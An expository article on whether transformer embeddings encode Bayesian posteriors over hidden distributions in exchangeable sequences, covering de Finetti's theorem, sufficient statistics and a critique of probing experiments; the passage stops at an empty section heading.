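# Probing language-model embeddings for latent generating distributions in exchangeable sequences

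## Exchangeable sequences, embeddings and probes

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next item of a sequence, usually a word or piece of a word. At every position it computes a long list of numbers, called an embedding, from which it makes its prediction. It is hard to say what the embedding should represent for ordinary text, but easier for artificial data in which a hidden process selects one probability distribution at the start and draws every item from it. Predicting such data well requires an estimate of the hidden distribution, so the embedding should contain some summary of it. Researchers look for that summary with a probe, a small second model that estimates a chosen quantity from the embedding. They have done this with small networks and synthetic sequences, and with large pretrained models and the topics of real documents.

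### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose someone has two coins. One lands heads 20% of the time and the other 70%. She picks one at random, out of sight, and tosses it ten times. (The numbers come from *Observing sequences*, a chapter of an online textbook.) Before the first toss, the probability of heads is 0.45, the average of the two biases. If the first toss is a head, the 70% coin is more likely to be the one she picked, and the probability of a second head rises to about 0.59. After a tail, the probability of heads on the second toss falls to about 0.34.

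So the tosses are dependent, although no toss physically affects another. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, describe this kind of dependence as informational, meaning that an observer learns something about each item from the others. An observer who already knew which coin was being tossed would learn nothing more about the next toss from the earlier ones.

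The order of the tosses, on the other hand, makes no difference to the probability of the whole sequence. Multiplying the successive predictions for heads, heads, tails gives 0.45 × 0.589 × 0.338. For tails, heads, heads the factors are 0.55 × 0.336 × 0.484. The individual factors differ, but both products come to 0.0895, up to rounding. A sequence with this property is exchangeable, which means that

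$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=p(x_{\pi(1)},\dots,x_{\pi(n)})$$

for every reordering $\pi$ of the positions. One consequence is that the prediction for the next toss ignores the order of the past ones. Drawing a bias once and then tossing always yields an exchangeable sequence, and a theorem of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti supplies the converse: an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if some such hidden draw had taken place.

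Tosses of a coin with a known bias are also exchangeable, but trivially so. They are independent, so earlier tosses don't change the probability that the next is a head, and Bernardo and Smith (2000) point out in *Bayesian Theory* that nobody can learn from experience under such a model. The interesting cases are sequences whose observations are dependent but whose joint probability is the same in any order.

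Suppose each toss of a coin repeats the previous result with probability 0.9. The sequence heads, heads, tails, tails is then 81 times as likely as heads, tails, heads, tails. Both sequences contain two heads and two tails, so an exchangeable model would have to give them equal probability.

Order matters even more in sentences than in this process. Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026) illustrate this in *The geometry of nonergodic composition* by scrambling a phrase into "I not you kid". Even coin-like data can fail to be exchangeable. Bernardo and Smith give the example of a drawing pin that one person tosses on odd turns and another person, with a different technique, tosses on even turns. The odd tosses may be exchangeable among themselves, and so may the even ones, but few people would treat the combined sequence as exchangeable.

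### Prior, posterior and prediction

Statisticians write $\theta$ for the parameters of the hidden distribution, the latent generating distribution. In the coin game $\theta$ is simply the bias. The prior is the probability distribution over $\theta$ before any data: one half for each coin. The posterior is the distribution over $\theta$ after the items so far. Bayes' rule gives it by multiplying each coin's prior probability by the probability that this coin would produce the observed tosses, and then rescaling so that the results sum to one. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the posterior probability of the 70% coin is

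$$w=\frac{0.5\cdot 0.7^{h}\,0.3^{t}}{0.5\cdot 0.7^{h}\,0.3^{t}+0.5\cdot 0.2^{h}\,0.8^{t}}.$$

Two heads and a tail give $w\approx 0.82$. The posterior predictive distribution is the forecast for the next item, averaged over the posterior. Here the probability of another head is 0.82 × 0.7 + 0.18 × 0.2, or about 0.61. Only the counts $h$ and $t$ enter the formula, as Ray and colleagues note of their own two-coin game, so a predictor could discard the sequence and keep the counts.

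The same scheme works when the bias can take any value between 0 and 1. If all values are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the next toss is a head after $s$ heads in $n$ tosses is $(s+1)/(n+2)$. Lecture slides by the statistician Daniel Roy apply this rule to the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and get a probability of 4/7 that the next item is a 1. Every arrangement of three 1s and two 0s has the same joint probability, 1/60.

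Roy introduces the rule through Pólya's urn, in which one repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. The procedure involves no hidden bias, yet the resulting sequences have the same probabilities as tosses of a coin with a randomly drawn bias. The latent distribution is therefore a way to describe the dependence among the items and need not physically exist. In experiments on synthetic data it does exist, because the researchers draw $\theta$ themselves. For suitable distributions they can also compute the exact posterior, which gives them a definite quantity to look for inside a network.

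### From a sequence to an embedding

These networks are mostly autoregressive transformers. An autoregressive model predicts each item from the items before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, divide the transformer into three parts. An input stage turns each token (a word, a piece of a word, or here a single toss) into a vector and adds information about its position. A stack of blocks then revises the vector at every position, layer by layer. The language modeling head converts the last block's vector at a position into a score for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

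Information moves between positions through attention, a step inside each block. To update position $n$, the network compares the vector there with those at positions 1 to $n$, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of transformed versions of the vectors. Later positions contribute nothing, so the network cannot copy the answer it is supposed to predict. Attention is well suited to coin tosses because equal weights on all the tosses would already yield the fraction of heads.

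The term "embedding" sometimes refers to the vector at the input stage, which is the same for a given word in every context. In the work on latent distributions it usually means the vector at the other end of the stack, just before the head. In the notation of Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*,

$$\phi_n=f(x_{1:n}),\qquad p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})=g(\phi_n).$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is the sequence so far, $f$ is everything the network does up to the embedding $\phi_n$, and $g$ is the remaining step from the embedding to the prediction. Since $g$ has no other input, the past can affect the prediction only through $\phi_n$, so two histories with the same embedding get the same prediction.

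This bottleneck applies to each prediction separately. When the next item arrives, the network computes $\phi_{n+1}$ by attending to vectors at all earlier positions, so $\phi_n$ does not have to preserve all the information about the items so far, as a running tally would.

### Probes

To build a probe, researchers first train the language model and then freeze its weights. They run further sequences through it, store the embeddings, and pair each embedding with a target, the quantity the probe should predict. For the coin, the target might be the number of heads or the posterior mean. They then fit the probe to predict the target from the embedding alone, and score it on sequences not used to train either model. In the 2024 preprint, Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 sequences to train the transformer in most of their experiments, another 3,000 to check the transformer and train the probe,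 and another 1,000 to test the probe.

The probe is usually linear, meaning each output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, plus a constant. If the target is a set of proportions, a softmax follows. Researchers use such a weak model because a large network could learn to compute a posterior from the raw tosses, so its success would reveal little about the embedding. Even a linear probe could recover the number of heads from an embedding that merely stored every toss, because that number is a sum of the tosses. Researchers therefore test separately whether the embedding retains the individual tokens.

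Researchers can also choose which vector to probe. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, used the final layer before the prediction head by default. They tried both single-token vectors and the average over all tokens, and kept whichever recovered the target best on each dataset. This is a reasonable way to test whether the information is present at all, but a less direct test of what the model has available when it makes a particular prediction, because the head does not receive the average.

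A probe's score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Ray and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences that each came from one of two hidden sources, then fitted a linear map from its internal vectors to the exact Bayesian beliefs about the source and its internal state. On held-out contexts the map reached an $R^2$ of about 0.985, where 1 would mean that it accounted for all the variation in the target. The same procedure on an untrained network reached about 0.45. Random layers evidently preserve enough of the input for a linear map to recover a fair amount of the target, so the evidence of learning is the difference between the two scores.

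A successful probe shows that the quantity can be decoded from the embedding. Researchers can only determine whether the network uses it by changing the embedding and observing the predictions. A linear probe may also fail when the information is present but in a form it cannot decode.

### What the embedding should contain

Earlier probing studies had found many kinds of information in embeddings, including parts of speech, sentence structure and sentiment. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues wanted to explain why embeddings contain such information, so they asked what $\phi_n$ must represent for the prediction of $x_{n+1}$ to be accurate.

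With two coins, the probability of a head is $0.2+0.5w$, so anyone could work out the posterior probability $w$ from the embedding of a network that predicts perfectly. With a continuous range of biases, the forecast alone does not determine the posterior. One head in two tosses and ten heads in twenty both lead to a forecast of one half, but the posterior is much narrower in the second case. One more head would move the forecast to 0.60 in the first case and only to 0.52 in the second. An embedding that held only the forecast would be enough to predict the next toss, and attention to the earlier positions could supply the information needed for later forecasts. So it is not obvious that training on next-item prediction should produce an embedding of the full posterior rather than just the forecast or a copy of the tosses.

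The result from Ray and colleagues is relevant here, though their sources had internal states and their data were not exchangeable. The beliefs they recovered from the vectors after the third of four blocks varied in five dimensions, while the next-token forecast varied in only two. Their network kept distinctions that mattered only for later tokens, even though it was trained to predict only the next token.

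The work on exchangeable data grew out of the study of topics. *Deep de Finetti*, released by Zhang and four co-authors in December 2023, used de Finetti's theorem to argue that language models should encode a document's mixture of topics, and tested the idea on synthetic documents and natural text. *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, a June 2024 preprint by Zhang, Michael Li and Thomas Griffiths, extended the argument to other kinds of hidden structure and tested it on small transformers, using synthetic data whose correct posteriors the researchers could calculate. A six-author article with the same title (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) merged the two projects and appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in July 2025.

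## What theory says the embedding must contain

Two pieces of statistical theory suggest that an embedding should summarise the hidden distribution. De Finetti's theorem turns the prediction of exchangeable data into inference about a hidden distribution, and the theory of sufficient statistics identifies which summaries of the data preserve everything relevant to that inference. The mathematics is secure, but the argument for applying it to one vector inside a transformer is weaker and depends on whether "prediction" means predicting only the next item or everything that follows.

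### De Finetti's theorem

Take an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s in which every finite stretch is exchangeable. De Finetti showed in 1930 that exactly one probability distribution $Q$ over the numbers $\theta$ between 0 and 1 then satisfies

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int_0^1\theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}\,dQ(\theta),\qquad s=x_1+\dots+x_n,$$

for every $n$. The right-hand side is the probability of the sequence under a two-stage procedure: draw a bias $\theta$ from $Q$, then toss a coin with that bias $n$ times. So $Q$ is the prior. The theorem also ties $\theta$ to something observable, because $\theta$ is the limit that the fraction of 1s approaches as the sequence goes on.

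The proof in Bernardo and Smith uses an urn model. Suppose the first $N$ items contain exactly $K$ ones. Exchangeability makes every arrangement of those ones equally likely, so the first $n$ items behave like $n$ draws without replacement from an urn of $N$ balls, $K$ of them marked 1. If $N$ is much larger than $n$, replacing the balls would hardly matter, so the draws have nearly the same probabilities as tosses of a coin with bias $K/N$. Since $K$ is uncertain, the probability of the $n$ items is an average over its possible values. As $N$ grows, the distribution of $K/N$ approaches $Q$.

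For items that are real numbers or words, a distribution $F$ takes the place of the single number $\theta$. Fortini and Petrone state this general version, in which the empirical distribution (how often each value has occurred so far) converges with probability one to some $F$, and given $F$ the items are independent draws from it. $F$ can have infinitely many degrees of freedom, so exchangeability alone does not reduce it to a short list of parameters. Bernardo and Smith derive the familiar families by assuming further symmetries. For instance, if the probabilities of the deviations from the sample mean depend only on the sum of their squares, then $F$ must be a normal distribution. In experiments on synthetic data, the researchers choose the family, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters.

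### From the joint probability to the next item

The probability of the next item, given the items so far, is the joint probability of $n+1$ items divided by the joint probability of the first $n$. Putting de Finetti's formula in both places gives

$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})=\frac{\int p(x_{n+1}\mid\theta)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta}{\int\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta}=\int p(x_{n+1}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid x_{1:n})\,d\theta.$$

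The second equality follows from Bayes' rule, because the product of the likelihoods and the prior, divided by the denominator, is the posterior. The correct forecast for exchangeable data is therefore the posterior predictive distribution, even if the predictor has no explicit representation of $\theta$.

In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang and colleagues connect this formula to training. An autoregressive model learns by maximising the sum of $\log p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})$ over positions, and for exchangeable data each term is the logarithm of such an integral. The true conditional probabilities maximise this sum on average, so a network trained to the optimum would output the posterior predictive distribution. This result does not establish what the network computes internally to produce that output.

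The forecasts of a perfect predictor of exchangeable data also determine the posterior. Suppose we sample the next item from the forecast, append it to the sequence, forecast again, and repeat. As the continuation grows, its fraction of 1s approaches some value, and over many such continuations these values follow the posterior for $\theta$. Bernardo and Smith accordingly describe the posterior as a limiting case of a predictive distribution. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) applies the idea to pretrained sequence models, treating uncertainty about a latent quantity as uncertainty about data not yet observed. But a transformer generating a continuation attends to all the earlier tokens at every step, so the posterior could be implicit in the network as a whole without being present in the embedding $\phi_n$.

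A predictor that ignores the order of past items does not necessarily define an exchangeable sequence. *Exchangeability, Predictive Distributions and Parametric Models* (Fortini, Ladelli and Regazzini, 2000) gives an example in which the first two items are independent, each a 0 with probability $\alpha$, and every later item is a 1 with probability equal to the fraction of 1s so far. These forecasts don't depend on the order of past items, but the sequence 0, 0, 1 has probability zero, while 0, 1, 0 has probability $\alpha(1-\alpha)/2$. The paper proves that the sequence is exchangeable if, given any past, the next two items also have the same joint probability in either order.

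### Draws without replacement

The theorem requires a sequence that could continue forever. Bernardo and Smith show that it can fail for a finite sequence, using two 0–1 items that always differ, like the two balls drawn from an urn that holds one red and one black. Red-black and black-red each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. If a hidden bias $\theta$ lay behind them, the probability of two reds would be the average of $\theta^2$, and the probability of two blacks would be the average of $(1-\theta)^2$. Both must be zero because the draws always differ, but no prior can achieve this, since the first average is zero only if $\theta$ is always 0 and the second only if $\theta$ is always 1.

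Larger urns fail for the same reason. Under a hidden bias, drawing a red can never lower the probability that the next ball is red, but removing a red from an urn does lower it. With five red and five black balls, the probability of red falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after three reds in four draws.

The counts are still an adequate summary when balls are drawn from an urn without replacement. If the urn starts with $R$ red balls among $N$, the probability that the next ball is red after $s$ reds in $n$ draws is $(R-s)/(N-n)$, which depends on the past only through $s$ and $n$. Bloem-Reddy and Teh, in *Probabilistic Symmetry and Invariant Neural Networks*, make the general point that the empirical measure, which keeps how often each value occurred and discards the order, plays a central role for both finite and infinite exchangeable sequences.

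The mixture formula is also nearly right when the items are a small part of a much longer exchangeable sequence. Bernardo and Smith cite a bound from Persi Diaconis and David Freedman for $n$ items with values 0 or 1 that belong to an exchangeable sequence of length $N$. With a suitable prior, the formula gives the probability of every event involving those $n$ items to within $2n/N$. For ten items out of a thousand, the error is at most 0.02.

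In their 2024 preprint, Zhang and colleagues state their result for finite exchangeable sequences and do not mention the exception. This does not affect their experiments, because they draw $\theta$ first and could extend any sequence indefinitely.

### Sufficient statistics

If a coin lands heads three times in ten tosses, all 120 possible arrangements of the heads are equally likely, whatever the coin's bias. The arrangement therefore gives no evidence about the bias beyond the count of heads. A statistic is any function $s(x_{1:n})$ of the data. It is sufficient for $\theta$ if the distribution of the data given the statistic does not depend on $\theta$. In Bayesian terms, the posterior given the statistic equals the posterior given all the data.

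Predictive sufficiency replaces the parameter with the future. Bernardo and Smith define a statistic as predictive sufficient if it gives the same probabilities as the full past for any set of items not yet observed, which includes

$$p(x_{n+1},\dots,x_{n+m}\mid x_{1:n})=p(x_{n+1},\dots,x_{n+m}\mid s(x_{1:n}))\quad\text{for every }m\ge 1.$$

For infinite exchangeable sequences, predictive sufficiency is equivalent to sufficiency for the posterior over $\theta$. A statistic that determines the posterior is enough for prediction because, in the forecast formula, the past affects the future only through the posterior. The converse holds because a long enough future reveals $\theta$ as a limiting frequency, so a statistic that gives the right probabilities for every possible future must also give the right posterior. Bernardo and Smith describe their proof as heuristic, but Fortini and colleagues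 establish the equivalence in a more general setting, with predictive sufficiency defined over the entire infinite future.

Conjugate models make such statistics easy to find. The distribution Beta$(a,b)$ over biases has a density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. Multiplying it by the likelihood $\theta^s(1-\theta)^{n-s}$ only changes the exponents, so the posterior is Beta$(a+s,\,b+n-s)$. The forecast is the posterior mean,

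$$p(x_{n+1}=1\mid x_{1:n})=\frac{a+s}{a+b+n}.$$

Zhang and colleagues train their network for coin-like data on sequences whose biases are drawn from Beta(2, 8), which has a mean of 0.2. After 3 successes in 10 tosses, the posterior is Beta(5, 15) and the forecast probability of success on the next toss is 5/20, or 0.25. This is halfway between the prior mean of 0.2 and the observed fraction of 0.3, because the prior has the same weight as ten tosses. The number of successes and the length of the sequence are the only facts about the data that affect the posterior and the forecast.

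The Gaussian-Gamma model has two unknowns, the mean $\mu$ of a normal distribution and its precision $\tau$, which is one over the variance. The prior draws $\tau$ from a gamma distribution with parameters $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$, and then $\mu$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_0$ and precision $\lambda_0\tau$. After $n$ observations the posterior has the same form, with

$$\lambda_n=\lambda_0+n,\qquad \mu_n=\frac{\lambda_0\mu_0+\sum x_i}{\lambda_0+n},\qquad \alpha_n=\alpha_0+\frac n2,$$

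$$\beta_n=\beta_0+\tfrac12\Big(\sum x_i^2+\lambda_0\mu_0^2-\lambda_n\mu_n^2\Big).$$

The posterior depends on the data only through $n$, the sum of the observations and the sum of their squares. The preprint sets $\alpha_0=5$ and the other three constants to 1. The observations 0, 4, 5 then give $\lambda_3=4$, $\mu_3=2.5$, $\alpha_3=6.5$ and $\beta_3=9.5$. The observations 1, 2, 6 give the same posterior, since each set sums to 9 and its squares sum to 41. An ideal observer will therefore make the same forecasts after seeing either set.

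The third conjugate model in the preprint draws waiting times from an exponential distribution whose rate has a Gamma$(\alpha,\beta)$ prior. The posterior is Gamma$(\alpha+n,\ \beta+\sum x_i)$, so the sequence length $n$ and the sum of the waiting times are enough to determine it.

### When no short summary exists

These three models owe their short summaries to a common algebraic form. Their densities belong to the exponential family, which means that one can write them as

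$$p(x\mid\theta)=k(x)\,c(\theta)\,\exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{J}\eta_j(\theta)\,u_j(x)\Big).$$

Multiplying $n$ such densities adds the exponents, so $\theta$ interacts with the data only through the $J$ sums $\sum_i u_j(x_i)$, however long the sequence. *Sufficient Statistics and Exchangeability* (2025), an online tutorial, illustrates this with survey data on 111 women without college degrees, who had 217 children between them. If the number of children per woman follows a Poisson distribution and its rate has a Gamma(2, 1) prior, the posterior is Gamma(219, 112), which depends on the individual answers only through their total.

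By the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, under certain regularity conditions, only exponential families have a sufficient statistic whose size stays fixed as the number of observations grows. For the Cauchy distribution, which resembles the normal but has much heavier tails, no summary shorter than the sorted list of observations is sufficient for an unknown centre. If the items are uniform between 0 and an unknown $\theta$, the largest observation and the sequence length are sufficient, although this is not a regular exponential family. The theorem does not apply here because the range of possible values changes with $\theta$.

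The theorem applies to embeddings because they have a fixed width (128 numbers in the preprint). Outside the exponential family and the theorem's exceptions, no smooth map into a vector of fixed width can be exactly sufficient for sequences of every length, so a network can only approximate a sufficient statistic on long sequences.

In such cases, Zhang and colleagues use the posterior itself as the probe's target. The posterior is always a sufficient summary, because the forecast formula depends on the past only through it. *KPD is a weak obstruction*, an online post, quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes on the same idea, that a reasoning robot that has stored the right probability density does not need to search its memory for the separate facts behind it. When there are finitely many hypotheses $h$, the posterior is a list of probabilities whose length does not grow with the data.

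The preprint's example has 784 hypotheses, each a rectangle with corners on a grid, and every item is a point drawn uniformly from the hidden rectangle. A rectangle that contains all $n$ points has a likelihood of one over its area to the power $n$; any other has a likelihood of zero. The target, the posterior, is therefore a vector of 784 probabilities. A far shorter sufficient statistic consists of $n$ and the smallest and largest coordinates on each axis, because these coordinates determine which rectangles contain all the points. Bernardo and Smith give the one-dimensional version, a uniform distribution over an unknown interval. An embedding could be sufficient by holding these values, and a linear probe for the 784 probabilities might then do badly, so choosing the posterior as the target is partly a guess about the format in which a network stores what it has learned.

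### The proposition about embeddings

Zhang and colleagues connect these ideas to language models with a proposition. They conclude that if a sequence is exchangeable and the network's forecast $g(f(x_{1:n}))$ is exact for every $n$, then the embedding $f(x_{1:n})$ is a sufficient statistic and fully specifies the posterior over $\theta$.

The proof has two steps. First, the forecast is a function of the embedding, so the embedding is predictive sufficient. Second, Bernardo and Smith showed that predictive and ordinary sufficiency are equivalent for exchangeable sequences, so the embedding is also sufficient in the ordinary sense.

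The two steps use "predictive sufficient" in different senses. The preprint defines it by the condition $p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})=p(x_{n+1}\mid s(x_{1:n}))$, which concerns only the next item, and the first step establishes only this condition. But the equivalence in the second step is a theorem about statistics that preserve the probabilities of all future items.

Under a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), observing one success in two tosses or ten in twenty gives the same probability, 1/2, that the next toss is a success. But the posteriors, Beta(2, 2) and Beta(11, 11), give different predictions for longer sequences. The probability that the next two tosses are both successes is 0.30 under Beta(2, 2) and about 0.26 under Beta(11, 11).

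A defender of the proposition could reply that sufficiency normally concerns samples of known size, and that a transformer receives positional information. This is a good reply for the models in the preprint. Given $n$, the coin forecast $(s+1)/(n+2)$ determines $s$. In the Gaussian-Gamma model, the full predictive distribution is a Student's $t$ distribution, and its centre and width determine both sums when $n$ is known. The exponential model works the same way.

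Fixing the length doesn't rescue the proposition in general, however. Suppose that the items are letters and that the hidden distribution is one of three, with equal prior probabilities:

| Hidden distribution | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Second | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Third | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The history a, a is equally likely under all three distributions, so the posterior stays at one third each, and averaging the three distributions gives a forecast of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4. The history b, c is possible only under the first distribution, so the posterior puts all its probability on that distribution, which gives the same forecast. Because the two histories have the same length and the same forecast, a perfect next-item predictor may assign them the same embedding, even though their posteriors are very different. The posteriors give different forecasts for the next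 two letters, since the probability that both are b is 5/48 after a, a and 3/48 after b, c.

The proposition is therefore false as the preprint words it. It would be true if it assumed that the embedding determines the probabilities of all later items, but next-item training does not require this of any single embedding. A network might still learn such embeddings, perhaps because a summary of the posterior is useful for later positions to attend to, but only experiments can establish whether transformers do this.

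The embedding may need to contain even less under some loss functions, because the proposition assumes that the network outputs a whole distribution. Zhang and colleagues note that, for their conjugate models, the best strategy under their loss is to predict the mean of the sequence so far. In the Gaussian-Gamma model, the ideal point forecast is $\mu_n$, which depends on $n$ and the sum of the observations but not on the sum of squares. They reasonably infer that finding the mean in the embedding would be unsurprising, and that finding the variance would be better evidence that the network infers sufficient statistics.

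### Copies, formats and imperfect predictors

Even a valid proof of sufficiency would leave many possible embeddings. Bernardo and Smith point out that the complete data set is always a sufficient statistic, so an embedding that stored every token would satisfy the proposition as well as one that stored a count. Most people use "summary" to mean something closer to a minimal sufficient statistic, which can be computed from any other sufficient statistic and so contains no superfluous detail. The argument does not imply that the embedding is minimal.

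Nor does sufficiency imply that a linear probe will succeed. Any reversible recoding of a sufficient statistic is also sufficient, including one that scrambles the count beyond the reach of a weighted sum. The architecture does guarantee one thing. When a softmax head produces the forecast, its scores are linear functions of the embedding, and the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the two forecast probabilities. For the Beta(2, 8) coin, a perfect network with such a head must therefore have an embedding from which a linear map recovers

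$$\log\frac{2+s}{8+n-s}.$$

A linear probe followed by a softmax can turn the embedding into the posterior mean, and the prediction head is already such a probe. Decoding the posterior mean of a coin's bias therefore shows little beyond the fact that the network predicts well. The posterior variance is a harder test if the sequences differ in length, because the prediction alone does not determine it.

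The argument also assumes a perfect predictor. Trained networks only come close, and some errors in the summary have almost no effect on the loss. If the correct forecast for the Beta(2, 8) coin is 0.25 and the network's count is too high by one, then after ten tosses the forecast rises to 0.30, which adds about 0.006 to the expected loss (in natural-logarithm units). After 500 tosses, the length of the sequences in most of the preprint's experiments, the same miscount moves the forecast by only 0.002 and adds about 0.00001. Training does very little to correct an error that small, so late in a long sequence a network could predict almost perfectly with only a rough count in its embedding.

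## Decoding known distributions from small transformers

In their 2024 preprint, Zhang and colleagues tested whether trained embeddings contain the posterior by training small transformers on sequences from the three conjugate models, on points scattered inside hidden rectangles, and on sequences from a hidden Markov model, which are not exchangeable. The probes recovered the target well in most of these experiments. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the same probes would have done on a network that had learned nothing, or on one that had learned only to predict an average.

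### Means, precisions and moments

The transformer has three layers with eight attention heads each, and its vectors hold 128 numbers. When the items are real numbers, a linear layer maps each one to a vector, replacing the usual table of word vectors. Every sequence from the conjugate models is 500 items long, so the network learns from about five million forecasts across the 10,000 training sequences. The probe has much less data, with only the embedding at the last item from each of 3,000 sequences. But a linear probe for a single number has only 129 adjustable values, which limits how much noise it can fit.

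The preprint describes the probe as a linear layer followed by a softmax, but a softmax cannot output a mean of 1.5, so the probes for numerical targets were presumably plain linear layers.

Zhang and colleagues trained some probes to predict the statistics themselves: the mean and precision of the normal data, the mean of the coin tosses and the mean of the waiting times. They trained others to predict moments of the posterior, which are averages of powers of the unknown parameter. For the waiting times, they used moments up to the fourth and divided the second, third and fourth by 10, 100 and 1,000 so that each would count about equally in fitting the probe.

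The linear probe recovered the statistics on the 1,000 test sequences. The preprint shows this in plots of decoded against true values but does not give an error value or an $R^2$. The match was less close for the moments of the normal data, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that the probe was too simple. The match improved when they added a hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and then increases linearly.

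This improvement does not mean that the embedding contained something beyond the sufficient statistics. After 500 items, the posterior for the precision $\tau$ is a gamma distribution with $\alpha_{500}=5+250=255$, so

$$\text{posterior mean of }\tau=\frac{255}{\beta_{500}},\qquad \text{posterior variance of }\tau=\frac{255}{\beta_{500}^2}.$$

The posterior variance of the precision equals its squared posterior mean divided by 255. Posterior means of 2, 5 and 10 correspond to variances of about 0.016, 0.098 and 0.39, and no straight line passes through these points. If an embedding stored only the exact posterior mean, a linear probe would therefore still get the variance wrong. A few ReLU units could approximate the curve.

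Because all the sequences have the same length, the experiment also has trouble distinguishing an embedding that encodes the posterior from one that encodes only a total. After $s$ successes in 500 tosses, the coin's posterior is Beta$(2+s,\,508-s)$, with mean $(2+s)/510$. A linear probe that can output $s$ can also output this mean by adding 2 and dividing by 510, so an embedding that encodes $s$ but nothing about the prior would pass the test. Probing for the coin's posterior variance adds no information, because at this length the variance equals $m(1-m)/511$, where $m$ is the posterior mean. For the waiting times, the posterior likewise depends on the data only through their total.

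A single probe fitted to embeddings from many positions would be a sharper test, because the prior's weight in the posterior mean shrinks as data accumulate. By the end of the sequence, the coin's prior hardly matters. With 200 successes in 500 tosses, the raw fraction is 0.400 and the posterior mean is 0.396.

### A variance that the loss does not require

The normal data are more interesting because two numbers remain unknown even at a fixed length. The preprint does not name the training loss, but the best strategy under it is to predict the mean so far. This strategy is consistent with squared error, which is minimised by forecasting the mean of the predictive distribution. It is not consistent with a loss that scores the whole distribution, which would also penalise a network for getting the width wrong.

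In many models, a network trained on squared error would still benefit from tracking the variance. Suppose the prior for the mean $\mu$ had a fixed precision $\kappa$, however noisy the data. For a known data precision $\tau$, the best estimate of $\mu$ would be

$$\frac{\kappa\mu_0+\tau\sum x_i}{\kappa+n\tau}.$$

The weight that the ideal forecast gives the data relative to the prior would normally depend on $\tau$, but $\tau$ cancels in the Gaussian-Gamma model because the prior sets $\kappa=\lambda_0\tau$. At every position, the ideal forecast is therefore a fixed linear function of the sum of the items so far. So if the loss was squared error, the network did not need the variance to forecast at the current position or any later one. That would rule out the most natural explanation for a summary that contains more than the forecast, which is that later positions use the extra information.

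Zhang and colleagues take the decodable variance as evidence of inference, but it could also be a by-product of the architecture. Each transformer layer contains a small feedforward network that processes the vector at each position separately. Suppose one unit outputs the amount by which an item $x$ exceeds 1, and another outputs the amount by which it falls short. Their sum is $|x-1|$. If attention in the next layer averages over all positions, the resulting vector contains the average distance of the items from 1.

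For normal data centred on 1, this average distance is about 0.8 times the standard deviation. With 500 items, an estimate of the standard deviation based on it has a typical error of 3.4%, compared with 3.2% for the usual sample standard deviation. Sequences centred elsewhere would need units with other thresholds, but random weights would give the many units in a layer of this size a variety of thresholds. The network might therefore contain a good estimate of the variance before any training, and training on squared error would create little pressure to remove it.

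One could distinguish these explanations by training the same network once on squared error and once on a loss that scores the full distribution, then comparing both with an untrained copy. If the variance were equally easy to decode from all three, decoding it would not be evidence of inference.

### Untrained networks and control tasks

The mean is even easier to obtain without training. In a transformer with random weights, the scores that attention converts into weights tend to be close together, so each earlier position receives a similar weight and the output is close to a plain average. For coin tosses, leaving aside information about position, attention averages copies of just two vectors, $v_0$ for tails and $v_1$ for heads. After $s$ heads in $n$ tosses the average is

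$$\Big(1-\frac sn\Big)v_0+\frac sn\,v_1.$$

As the fraction of heads rises, this point moves along a straight line from $v_0$ to $v_1$, and a linear probe can recover its position on the line. For real-valued items, the average is also a linear function of the sample mean, at least before the network rescales its vectors. Later layers distort this signal, but each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, so some of the signal remains.

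A probing study therefore needs an untrained baseline like the one Ray and colleagues used. Their baseline $R^2$ of 0.45 came from data with changing internal states, which a plain average summarizes poorly. The baseline could be much higher for the mean of an exchangeable sequence. The preprint does not report an untrained baseline for any of its experiments, so it is unclear how much of the recovered mean and variance comes from training.

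Random networks can do more than average their inputs. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) trained only the embedding layers of transformers and left all the other weights at their random initial values. Training could therefore change only how inputs and outputs were encoded, not what the random layers computed. The networks still learned decimal addition, modular arithmetic, parenthesis balancing and the recall of associations presented in context. A frozen network with random input vectors is less capable than these, but the result shows that useful computation inside a transformer need not come from training its layers.

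A probe can also supply some of the computation itself, especially if it has a hidden layer. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure this. To check a probe for parts of speech, they assigned a random tag to every word in the vocabulary and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags from the embeddings. The probe can do well on this task only by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores highly on both, its success on the real task is weak evidence about the embeddings. Linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers, so the better match to the posterior moments from a probe with a hidden layer may partly reflect the probe's own computation.

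Control tasks of this kind rely on words that recur, so that the same word can appear in both the probe's training and test data. Long random sequences almost never recur, and no probe could predict random labels for new ones. A more useful control for coin tosses would be a quantity that is as easy to compute as the number of heads but useless for prediction, such as the number of heads in odd positions minus the number in even positions. If a linear probe recovered this difference as accurately as the total number of heads, the embedding would contain much more than a sufficient statistic.

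### Hidden rectangles

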